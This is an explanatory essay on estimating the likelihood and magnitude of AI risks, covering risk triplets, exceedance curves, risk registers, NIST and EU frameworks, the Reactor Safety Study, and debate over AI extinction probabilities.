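# Estimating the likelihood and magnitude of AI risks, from catastrophes to labour disruption

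## What an estimate of AI risk has to contain

Estimating AI risk means working out how likely a harm from artificial intelligence is and how much damage it would do. Governments do this to decide which dangers to prepare for, AI developers to decide whether a model is safe to release, and ordinary companies to decide which uses of AI carry risks they can accept. Some harms are sudden, such as a biological attack that a terrorist plans with a chatbot's help. Others build up over years, such as the loss of clerical jobs, or the carbon dioxide from power stations that supply data centres.

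Most of the vocabulary comes from engineers who estimated the risks of reactors, dams and aircraft, and much of it is meant for cases where something breaks at a particular moment. It therefore works fairly well for the biological attack but badly for the clerical jobs, which causes problems at almost every step of the work.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The standard definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two consultants who wrote amid public argument over nuclear power. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Together the answers make a triplet of a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its damage (x). The risk is the complete list of triplets:

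R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Each scenario is a category. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice. No list is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a last row called "other" for everything nobody thought of, and they want a probability on that row too. They admit that this looks like a trick, but it lets analysts use evidence to estimate the risk from scenarios they missed, starting with the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened so far. That evidence is weaker for AI than for a reactor design with decades of operation behind it, because AI systems are new and change within months, so the "other" row in an AI analysis should probably have a large probability.

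The p in the triplet also needs a definition. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of flights that crash, and "probability" for a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. They fix the scale with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence you would have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. This definition lets people put numbers on events that have never happened. It also answers the common objection that the data are too scarce for probabilities, because probability is meant for situations where data are scarce. But such a probability is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and little is known about AI catastrophes.

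Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, apply the definition to AI, describing risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of the outcomes. They also warn against treating a measure of what a model can do, such as how well it answers questions about viruses, as an estimate of risk, which most public attempts do. Such a score describes a source of risk and is one input to an estimate of harm. The analyst also has to specify who would use the model, against what target and through which steps.

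### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

The simplest way to reduce a list of triplets to one figure is to multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. This sum is the expected loss. TU Delft's textbook page *Definition of Risk* explains that a probability per year times a damage in euros gives euros per year. An insurer or a budget officer can work with a figure in that unit.

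Kaplan and Garrick nevertheless call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk. An example with invented figures shows why. A company faces two AI risks. Risk A is that its customer-service chatbot makes costly mistakes. In any year, there is a 40% chance that they cost $1 million, a 10% chance that they cost $4 million and a 2% chance that they cost $10 million. Risk B is an AI-assisted cyberattack on its payment system, with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, a 0.4% chance of a $100 million loss and a 0.05% chance of a $1 billion loss. Both risks have an expected loss of $1 million a year.

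| Chance per year of losing more than… | Risk A: chatbot mistakes | Risk B: cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 52% | 1.45% |
| $2 million | 12% | 1.45% |
| $5 million | 2% | 1.45% |
| $50 million | 0% | 0.45% |
| $500 million | 0% | 0.05% |

*Invented figures, for illustration.*

Each column of the table is an exceedance curve, which gives the probability of a loss larger than any given size. To draw one, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one backwards. The best-known examples appeared in the Reactor Safety Study, an American report on nuclear accidents, which plotted the frequency of air crashes, dam failures and other man-made disasters against the number of people they kill.

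A company with $200 million in reserves can survive any year of Risk A. Risk B has a 0.05% chance of bankrupting it each year, or about 1% over twenty years. Risk B is also easy to overlook, since ten years of company records would have an 86% chance of showing no loss from it. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, accepts that expected loss is useful to someone who cares about averages, but argues that it is inadequate for anyone who puts more weight on the extremes. Most people responsible for public safety put more weight on the extremes.

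The analyst is usually unsure of the probabilities themselves, so Kaplan and Garrick want a family of curves rather than a single one. Damage can also come in several kinds. If an accident can cause both deaths and property losses, for example, the curve becomes a surface that gives the chance of exceeding both a given number of deaths and a given dollar loss. Combining the two into a single number requires someone to decide how many dollars a death is worth, which data about the accident can't settle.

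### What "a 10% risk" leaves out

Suppose a consultant tells a company with 2,000 staff that AI creates "a 10% risk of job loss". The sentence sounds like an estimate, but it has almost no content until the consultant adds a period, a population, a unit and a baseline. (The figures that follow are again illustrations.)

The period changes the number most visibly. If each worker faces a constant 10% chance of losing their job every year, about 65% will have lost their jobs after ten years. If the 10% covers the whole decade, the yearly chance is only about 1%. Sometimes it makes more sense to measure risk per use of the system than over a period of time; Paté-Cornell describes probabilities per time unit or per operation. A chatbot error that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about a hundred times a day in a system that handles 100 million conversations a day.

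The population matters as much, because 10% of the 2,000 staff is 200 people, while 10% of the 100 who work in the call centre is ten. The consultant might also mean a 10% chance that the company closes its whole operation. The expected number of lost jobs would still be 200, but the actual number would be either 2,000 or none. The unit matters too, because a company can cut a tenth of its posts without dismissing anyone. "Job loss" could mean dismissals, posts that the company leaves empty when people retire, or years of earnings lost by those who have to leave.

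The baseline is the harm that would happen without the AI system, and the uplift is what the system adds. If 10% of a company's 2,000 staff lose their jobs this year and 8% would have lost them anyway, AI accounts for two percentage points, or 40 people. If the baseline is 1%, AI accounts for 180. Uplift can be negative, as when an AI system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risk, says in *Framing Risk* (2023) that systems meant to assist or replace human activity need a baseline for comparison. It adds that this baseline is difficult to set up because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them in different ways.

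### Forms of estimate, and harms without an event

A qualitative estimate uses words with no fixed numerical meaning, such as "unlikely" or "severe". A semi-quantitative estimate places the risk in a band that has numerical limits or a score, such as "band 2, meaning 1–5% a year". A quantitative estimate is a number or a probability distribution in stated units. Touzet and colleagues give the UK's National Risk Register as a semi-quantitative example, because it scores threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks and plots them on one grid of likelihood against impact.

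Paté-Cornell objects to describing risks in words when the case is complicated. She argues that verbal descriptions mix what people know with what they fear or want, give no rational way to compare risks, and hide the connections between failures, which makes joint failures look less likely than they are. She accepts them where the right response is obvious or an emergency leaves no time. Touzet and colleagues also favour numbers, but concede that precise ones are not always feasible. Both "unlikely" and "3%" are incomplete without a time period and a population.

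In *Framing Risk*, NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. That definition fits a cyberattack but not a gradual harm, which builds up over time and across many people without a single event to start it. For example, the probability that AI will displace at least some workers is practically 100%, but that figure is of no use to a government, which needs to know how many workers will be displaced and how soon.

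An exceedance curve can express the estimate by giving the chance that harm exceeds each level. An analyst might put the chance that AI displaces more than 1% of a country's workers by 2035 at 90%, more than 5% at 40%, and more than 15% at 5% (these figures are also invented). The curve for a gradual harm like this starts near 100%, so the informative part is how fast it falls, while the curve for a rare disaster starts at the small chance that any harm occurs. A typical risk register has one cell for likelihood and one for magnitude, so it cannot record such a curve.

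### A register row, done badly and done well

A risk register is a table of risks, usually with a likelihood, a magnitude, an owner who answers for the risk, and a response for each. Large organisations keep several registers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how registers from lower levels feed into one risk profile for the whole enterprise. The entries have to be comparable for this to work. NIST's bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), recommends stating technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can weigh them against other risks.

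The row below concerns payment fraud at an imaginary company. Every figure is an illustration.

| Field | Filled in badly | Filled in well |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Deepfakes | A criminal posing as an executive persuades finance staff to send more than €50,000 to a false account |
| Period and population | (blank) | Calendar year 2027; the 40 employees who can release payments |
| Likelihood | Medium | 6% that it happens at least once; plausible range 2–15% |
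| Baseline | (blank) | 2% if criminals had no voice-cloning tools, so the uplift is 4 points |
| Magnitude | High | €50,000 to €2 million after recoveries; average €400,000 |
| Evidence | (blank) | Two attempts in three years, both unsuccessful; claims data from the company's bank |
| Owner | IT | Head of treasury |
| Response | Monitor | Staff call back on a known number before any payment over €50,000 |

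The bad version appeals mainly because nobody can show that it is wrong. The good version can be corrected, since three frauds in 2027 would be strong evidence that 6% was too low. It also helps in deciding whether to call back. The expected loss is 6% of €400,000, or €24,000 a year. If calling back costs €5,000 a year in staff time and stops half the frauds, it saves an expected €12,000 a year and is worth doing.

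The row still covers only losses to the company. This is normal for a corporate register, but it is a serious limitation for AI risks because many of them fall on other people. For example, a company that replaces 200 employees with software records the saving but not the employees' lost income.

### Who asks for these estimates

MAP 5.1, a subcategory of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, covers the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact (both potentially beneficial and harmful)". According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations should identify and document likelihood and magnitude based on the system's expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders or other data. NIST prescribes no scale, unit or period. Including benefits matters because the same system often leads to both job losses and cheaper services.

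MAP 5.1 can cover every kind of harm. The University of California, Berkeley guidance *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) places labour-market disruption under MAP 5.1, alongside weapons misuse and loss of control. The environmental impact of training and managing models has its own subcategory, Measure 2.12.

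NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on the web version of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2023 wording of Measure 2.12 does not mention climate change, so that instruction alone would not remove the measure. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0. The emblem on the announcement still shows the four functions. Version 1.0 remains current until NIST adopts a final text.

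The European Union's counterpart applies to far fewer organisations and is more detailed. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which it calls models "with systemic risk", and a Code of Practice offers them a way to comply. The Code is voluntary and was released on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027.

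Under Measure 3.4 of that chapter, signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. The estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The chapter gives three examples: a score such as "moderate" or "critical"; a matrix in words, such as "probability: unlikely" against "impact: high"; and a matrix with a range of percentages against a range of damage in euros. The first two contain no numbers, so a company can comply without giving any. The third is labelled "quantitative", though most risk analysts would call its ranges semi-quantitative. None of the examples includes a time period, a population or a baseline.

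AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the chapter's provisions on modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice. They are a major advance over publishing capability scores alone. However, the article also says the chapter imposes a duty to quantify probability and severity, and the text requires less than that.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

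- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents (CBRN) that a model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers.

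The company has to identify any other risks itself. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on the chapter's examples, which include "the environment" and "economic security" but do not mention employment. The company then considers whether each risk is systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Job displacement could plausibly meet all three criteria. Data-centre emissions do not fit the first well, because they come from the amount of computing, whatever the model can do. Several further characteristics that count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, such as speed and a small number of actors causing disproportionate harm, describe attacks much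 better than slow change.

### Three entries to estimate

An imaginary national register of AI risks might contain the following three entries.

| | AI-enabled catastrophe | Job displacement | Data-centre emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Attackers kill a large number of people with help from an AI model | Employers cut jobs because AI does the work | Power stations burn more fuel to supply AI data centres |
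| Population | Everyone who could be a victim | One country's workforce | Everyone the added warming affects |
| Unit of magnitude | Deaths | Workers displaced; years of earnings lost | Tonnes of carbon dioxide; dollars of damage |
| Baseline | What the same attackers could do without AI | Job losses from all other causes | Emissions without the AI demand |
| Main unknown | Whether it happens | How many workers, and how fast | How much AI adds, and what the damage is worth |
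| Place in the EU Code | Always assessed, if CBRN or cyber | Not named; nearest example is "economic security" | "The environment" is an example to consider |

For the catastrophe, nearly all the effort goes into estimating a small probability that can't be derived from records of past events. The emissions are already happening, so their likelihood is 100%, and a risk register ranked by likelihood would put them at the top however modest the damage. Job displacement falls between the two because some of it is certain and the extreme versions are speculative. Its baseline is large, since workers lose jobs every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

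## Choosing between words, bands and numbers

An analyst could enter each of these three risks in the register as a word, a band or a number. Numbers take the most work and attract the most criticism, but colleagues can more easily check the assumptions behind them and find where they disagree. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that an AI-assisted attack disrupts a city's water supply at 2% a year (the figures in this example are invented). She assumes that 20 groups would like to carry out such an attack, a tenth of them try in a given year, and 1% of attempts succeed. If a colleague accepts the first two assumptions but thinks 5% of attempts succeed, his estimate is about 10%, and they both know that they disagree about how well water companies defend themselves. If they had written "unlikely" and "possible", they might not have noticed the disagreement.

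Numerical estimates also let other people check a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 2% chance, about two should happen, and ten would suggest that the estimates were too low. A regulator can set a numerical limit and compare estimates with it. Checking accuracy and applying a limit are both much harder with a claim that a risk is "low". Anthropic made such a claim in 2026 about catastrophic harm from its models, and the evaluation group METR then reviewed it.

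### How people read "unlikely"

In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

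Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range, so that "probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points. Without such a key, even professional readers interpret the phrases very differently. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, another CIA analyst, describes a test in which 23 NATO officers put numbers on common phrases. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed about most of the others.

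A key that defines probability words only partly prevents misreading. In the key published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "very likely" means more than 90% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, asked volunteers what probability these words conveyed in sentences from IPCC reports. Their answers were closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely than the scientists did. Their existing beliefs about climate change also affected their answers. Budescu and colleagues found the same tendency towards 50% in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Printing the numerical range next to the word,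 inside the sentence, brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

AI developers could immediately start adding a numerical range and a date to the words they use for probability. One of the EU Code's examples of an acceptable estimate is "probability: unlikely". Writing "unlikely (1–5% by the end of 2028)" instead would take a few more characters and rule out most of the misreadings.

### The Reactor Safety Study

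A number can be inaccurate even when everyone agrees on what it means. Nuclear power provides the best test of whether rough numbers are worth having. Its regulators faced a danger of catastrophe with almost no accidents to learn from.

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had tried several times to estimate the danger. According to an official history, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016), a 1957 report described alarming consequences from a worst-case accident but could not give its probability. Some experts consulted for the report refused to offer a number because they thought doing so would suggest that such a number could exist. In the mid-1960s, a contractor working on an update estimated yearly probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC found these too optimistic to believe and did not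 publish the update.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a much larger attempt. His team traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core and combined data on pumps, valves and human mistakes into a probability for each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the AEC's successor as regulator, published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980. The stated uncertainty on accident probabilities was a factor of five in either direction. The executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American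 population centre.

Critics attacked the calculations and the reassuring tone, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but could not say by how much. Some mistakes, such as ignoring operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, made reactors look more dangerous than they were. Others made them look safer, especially the study's poor handling of failures that share a cause, as when a maintenance crew makes the same error on two backup pumps. Treating such failures as independent can make a disaster look thousands of times less likely than it is. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts,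 the chance that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent, but close to one in 1,000 if the same mistake disables both.

The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They also complained that the NRC had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe and neglected the Rasmussen study's most useful finding, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk.

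In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable. This was only a partial rejection of the study, although newspapers reported it as a rejection of the whole. In its policy statement, which NRC staff lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) later sent to a licensing appeal board, the NRC also supported wider use of the study's method in regulation. Its staff could still use individual parts of the study where the data were good enough.

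### What Three Mile Island did to the estimate

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Cooling pumps failed, a relief valve stuck open, and the control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators shut down pumps that the core needed. It was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had singled out.

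The study had not predicted the accident itself. As Bartel explains, the team had analysed a different reactor design, and none of its sequences had operators turning off the pumps because they misread an instrument. The accident also gives little support to the headline figure. American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000 per year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%, or about 10% at the upper end of the study's own range. One accident can't refute the estimate, but it fits the reviewers' complaint that the error bands were too narrow. Robert Budnitz, one of the reviewers and later an NRC official, however, later judged the frequencies "more or less right".

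The study was therefore much better at showing where the danger lay than at measuring its total size. This is a good reason to attempt numerical models of AI risk, even if nobody should trust the totals yet. For example, a model of an AI-assisted biological attack might show that acquiring materials is a bigger obstacle than acquiring knowledge, and that finding could hold even if the overall probability were wrong by a factor of 100.

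The comparison is limited because Rasmussen's team could draw on records of how often valves and pumps fail, while AI analysts have few such records and must account for attackers who adapt to defences. Even for reactors, Frank von Hippel, another of the seven reviewers, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than operating experience alone could establish. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an article from the American Nuclear Society, warns that the eventual success obscures decades of frustrated attempts to calculate accident probabilities.

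### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extinction probabilities

Some critics think such a method has no basis when applied to the most extreme AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument most fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object only to using estimated probabilities of human extinction from AI to justify public policy, not to academics making such forecasts or companies using them. They argue that governments must be able to explain the number to people who disagree, such as developers who want to release their models openly, because governments impose burdens on them.

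One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, which together are called a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers, and choosing different records might change the answer by 20%. For human extinction from AI, the reference classes forecasters have tried include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the central questions of whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

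A good theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They can also calculate from physics how large an impact would ruin world agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and politics.

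Estimates then rest on personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled general forecasters. Their written explanations contained few quantitative models and much speculation about superintelligent machines of the kind anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers from a forecaster's track record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a separate set of events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says ε = 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. This affects only a fraction ε of G's forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, each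 of those scores worse by about ε, so G's average score is worse by about ε², or 0.0001. Chance variation in the scores is far larger, with a variance of about 0.1, so F needs on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts to score reliably better than G. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, the figure is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters to overstate the risk of extinction from AI. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. These biases matter because, when billions of lives are at risk, even a 1% probability can seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.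 Policymakers may misread the figure too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%, about a thousand times higher than what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

They think governments should adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They accept forecasts of outcomes that are nearer and better defined, such as effects on the labour market.

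### Replies to the argument

The calculation about F and G depends heavily on assuming that the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events, most of the chance variation cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. A test made up of rare events needs far fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is only 5%. A few hundred questions would therefore expose someone who habitually gives 1% to one-in-a-million events. Checking a forecast of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events, which is rarely practical. Skill at predicting rare bank failures or epidemics also might not carry over to AI, so this part of their argument still holds.

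More seriously, people who avoid numbers still make judgments about probability. One reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if the risk is so uncertain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly risk of a catastrophe whose harm a government values at $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of catastrophe without it is above 0.02%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if nobody writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but it is weaker when the harm might be irreversible by the time there is proof.

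Another reader points out that a policymaker needs to know how much a rule would reduce the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. Even the risk without safety work is hard to define, because companies already try to make AI do what users want in order to sell it. The missing information seems to me a better objection than unreliability, since even a perfectly accurate probability would not give the policymaker the figure she needs. Forecasters can partly meet this objection by estimating the risk twice, with the rule and without it.

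Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a percentage for extinction with no model behind it is a poor basis for an expensive policy. Their argument is weaker against estimates for smaller catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, because analysts have evidence about at least some of the steps involved. It is also no reason to prefer "negligible" to "below 1 in 10,000", since the number is just as uncertain but easier to challenge.

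### What numbers leave out, and what people use them for

Even reliable numbers can distort a risk register if only some risks have them. In the University of California, Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call probabilistic risk assessment highly useful, but warn that relying on it alone may produce "a one-sided focus" on dangers that have meaningful probability estimates. They want qualitative assessments as well, partly to cover gradual harms such as large-scale discrimination.

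In the imaginary register, this bias would favour emissions over the other two entries, because an analyst can estimate emissions from electricity use. The cell for the catastrophe would be empty, and a busy reader may treat that as zero. The same bias can distort a single entry, because dismissals are recorded but nobody lists the young people a company would have hired if it had not bought an AI system. Other factors also affect which risks get attention. Raman and colleagues leave environmental harm outside their scope, although much of it is easier to measure than the deception and loss of human control that they include.

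People can also use numbers to support a decision they have already made. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history with the same title as the 1975 report, the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock writes that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The report gave them scientific-sounding figures. NRC staff later checked how the agency had used the report and found only a few cases in which it had played a substantive part in licensing. But they also said its results might have improperly calmed concerns about particular safety problems.

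Verbal ratings and scores are at least as easy to skew as numerical estimates. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that teams building AI systems have strong incentives to describe risks as manageable, because a high rating may delay a launch or require spending on controls. They propose replacing general questions such as "How likely is a biased decision?" with factual ones, such as whether anyone has tested the system for bias. A numerical estimate at least has assumptions that outsiders can challenge, if the organisation publishes them. The organisation should also write down, before the estimate is finished, which results would change its decision.

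### A rule for choosing

The last point suggests that an analyst should first work out how large the risk would have to be to change the decision, as in the example of the $1 billion safety rule. She should then use the least precise form of estimate that can show whether the risk is above or below that level, as long as the data can support it.

| Form | What the data must support | Decisions it suits |
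|---|---|---|
| Words, with reasons | A description of how the harm could happen | The same action makes sense at every plausible level of risk |
| Band with numerical limits | A defensible lower and upper limit | Sorting many risks, or a choice whose break-even point lies outside the band |
| Number with a range | Records of similar events, or a model whose parts someone has tested | How much to spend, how many people to help, whether a risk exceeds a set limit |

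High stakes justify putting more effort into an estimate, but they do not make more data available. Lewis and colleagues sensibly advised that, where data are thin, analysts should still map the ways an accident could happen, give upper and lower bounds where they can, and state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to quantify the rest. If analysts cannot defend even a bound, they should enter "unknown" in the register, which is a different claim from "low".

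When the range includes the break-even point, the best response depends on whether the harm is reversible. If it is, the organisation can act on its central estimate and correct course later. If it isn't, the organisation should give more weight to the upper end of the range and prefer precautions that it can later relax. Raman and colleagues suggest comparing the upper end of a confidence interval with the limit, and leaving a margin of safety. Some precautions don't require a probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for outcomes considered unacceptable.

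The three entries show how this works (all the figures are illustrations).

Analysts think the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 500, and the government values the harm at $500 billion. A screening programme that costs $500,000 a year and would prevent a fifth of such attacks breaks even if the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 200,000. This is below the whole band, so the government should go ahead without debating the exact probability. A programme with the same effect that costs $50 million a year breaks even at 1 in 2,000, which is inside the band, so whether it is worth the money depends on where in the band the true probability lies. A single "best guess" would hide this. Since the deaths are irreversible and the government can cancel the programme, there is a good case for running it for a few years while collecting better evidence.

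A labour ministry deciding how many retraining places to fund next year needs a number with a range, such as 60,000 displaced workers, plausibly between 20,000 and 150,000. It can start from employment records, add places during the year, and soon check how accurate the forecast was. Nobody has data that would justify a precise probability that a third of all workers will lose their jobs within ten years. But if the decision is only whether to draft an emergency income scheme, which is cheap, it is enough to say "we cannot rule this out" and give reasons.

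For data-centre emissions, only the magnitude needs estimating. If AI data centres use an extra 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and generating each kilowatt-hour releases between 0.3 and 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the extra emissions are between 600,000 and 1 million tonnes a year. Reporting this as "moderate" would throw away information the analyst already has. The damage in dollars is much less certain, because it also depends on the value the government puts on a tonne of carbon dioxide, so the register should list it separately.

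## Rating risks with scales and matrices

Most risk registers rate risks in bands. A team rates each risk on a likelihood scale and a severity scale, and a grid called a risk matrix combines the two ratings into one priority, usually a colour. A team can learn a lot from carefully built scales, but the matrix is much harder to defend.

### Building the two scales

Likelihood scales work better when their bands span equal multiples rather than equal numbers of percentage points. With five bands of 20 percentage points each, a 19% chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both fall in the lowest band, along with almost every catastrophe. The UK's National Risk Register, which *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) took as its model, uses bands of under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each band up means that a risk is about five times as likely.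 *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends such scales for both likelihood and severity, because they better distinguish hazards that differ enormously in size.

Narrow bands separate more risks but require better evidence. The bands should meet without gaps, and the lowest cut-off should be well below the probability of the rarest event that matters. A register of payroll errors can use 0.1% a year as its lowest cut-off, but in a register of AI catastrophes that would put a 1-in-2,000 chance in the same band as a 1-in-a-billion chance. All the ratings also need to cover the same period.

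A severity scale needs a unit, such as deaths or dollars, and limits in that unit for each level. If harms are measured in several units, the scale needs a column for each, and the team has to decide how many deaths belong on the same level as a $1 billion loss. AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a scale with ten categories of harm and does not claim that the levels are equivalent across categories. However, anyone who sorts a list of harms from different categories by level treats the levels as equivalent.

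### Two scales in words

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, offer a five-level impact scale for use before an AI system causes harm. They took it almost unchanged from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing risks to information systems. CSET's scale, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, rates incidents that have already happened.

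| Level | Barrett and colleagues | CSET scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low: negligible effects | Negligible: a small inconvenience or cost that is easy to put right |
| 2 | Low: limited effects, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people | Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties |
| 3 | Moderate: serious effects, such as significant financial loss or injuries that do not threaten life | Moderate: injuries but no deaths, or material effects on finances, property, politics or civil liberties |
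| 4 | High: severe or catastrophic effects, such as major financial loss, death or life-threatening injury | Severe: a few deaths or grave injuries, or significant regional or national disruption |
| 5 | Very high: several severe or catastrophic effects | Critical: many deaths, or serious national or global disruption |

One death is enough for a "high" rating on the first scale, which has only one level above that. A fatal delivery-robot accident and a pandemic could therefore be rated one level apart, or even the same. Barrett and colleagues partly compensate by adding factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society, such as the same failure in many essential services at once, bias that affects a large part of the population, and AI that improves its own algorithms. The list should help a team notice a large risk, but it describes causes of harm and gives no way to estimate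 how much harm would follow. Barrett and colleagues also allow teams to use numerical thresholds instead, which is better when there is enough data.

CSET's scale rates near misses as if the harm had happened, so an incident in which a robot almost kills someone is "severe". This makes sense for learning from accidents, but an analyst who used the ratings to estimate average harm would overstate it. A separate field records whether harm occurred. Of the 100 incidents on the page, it lists 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

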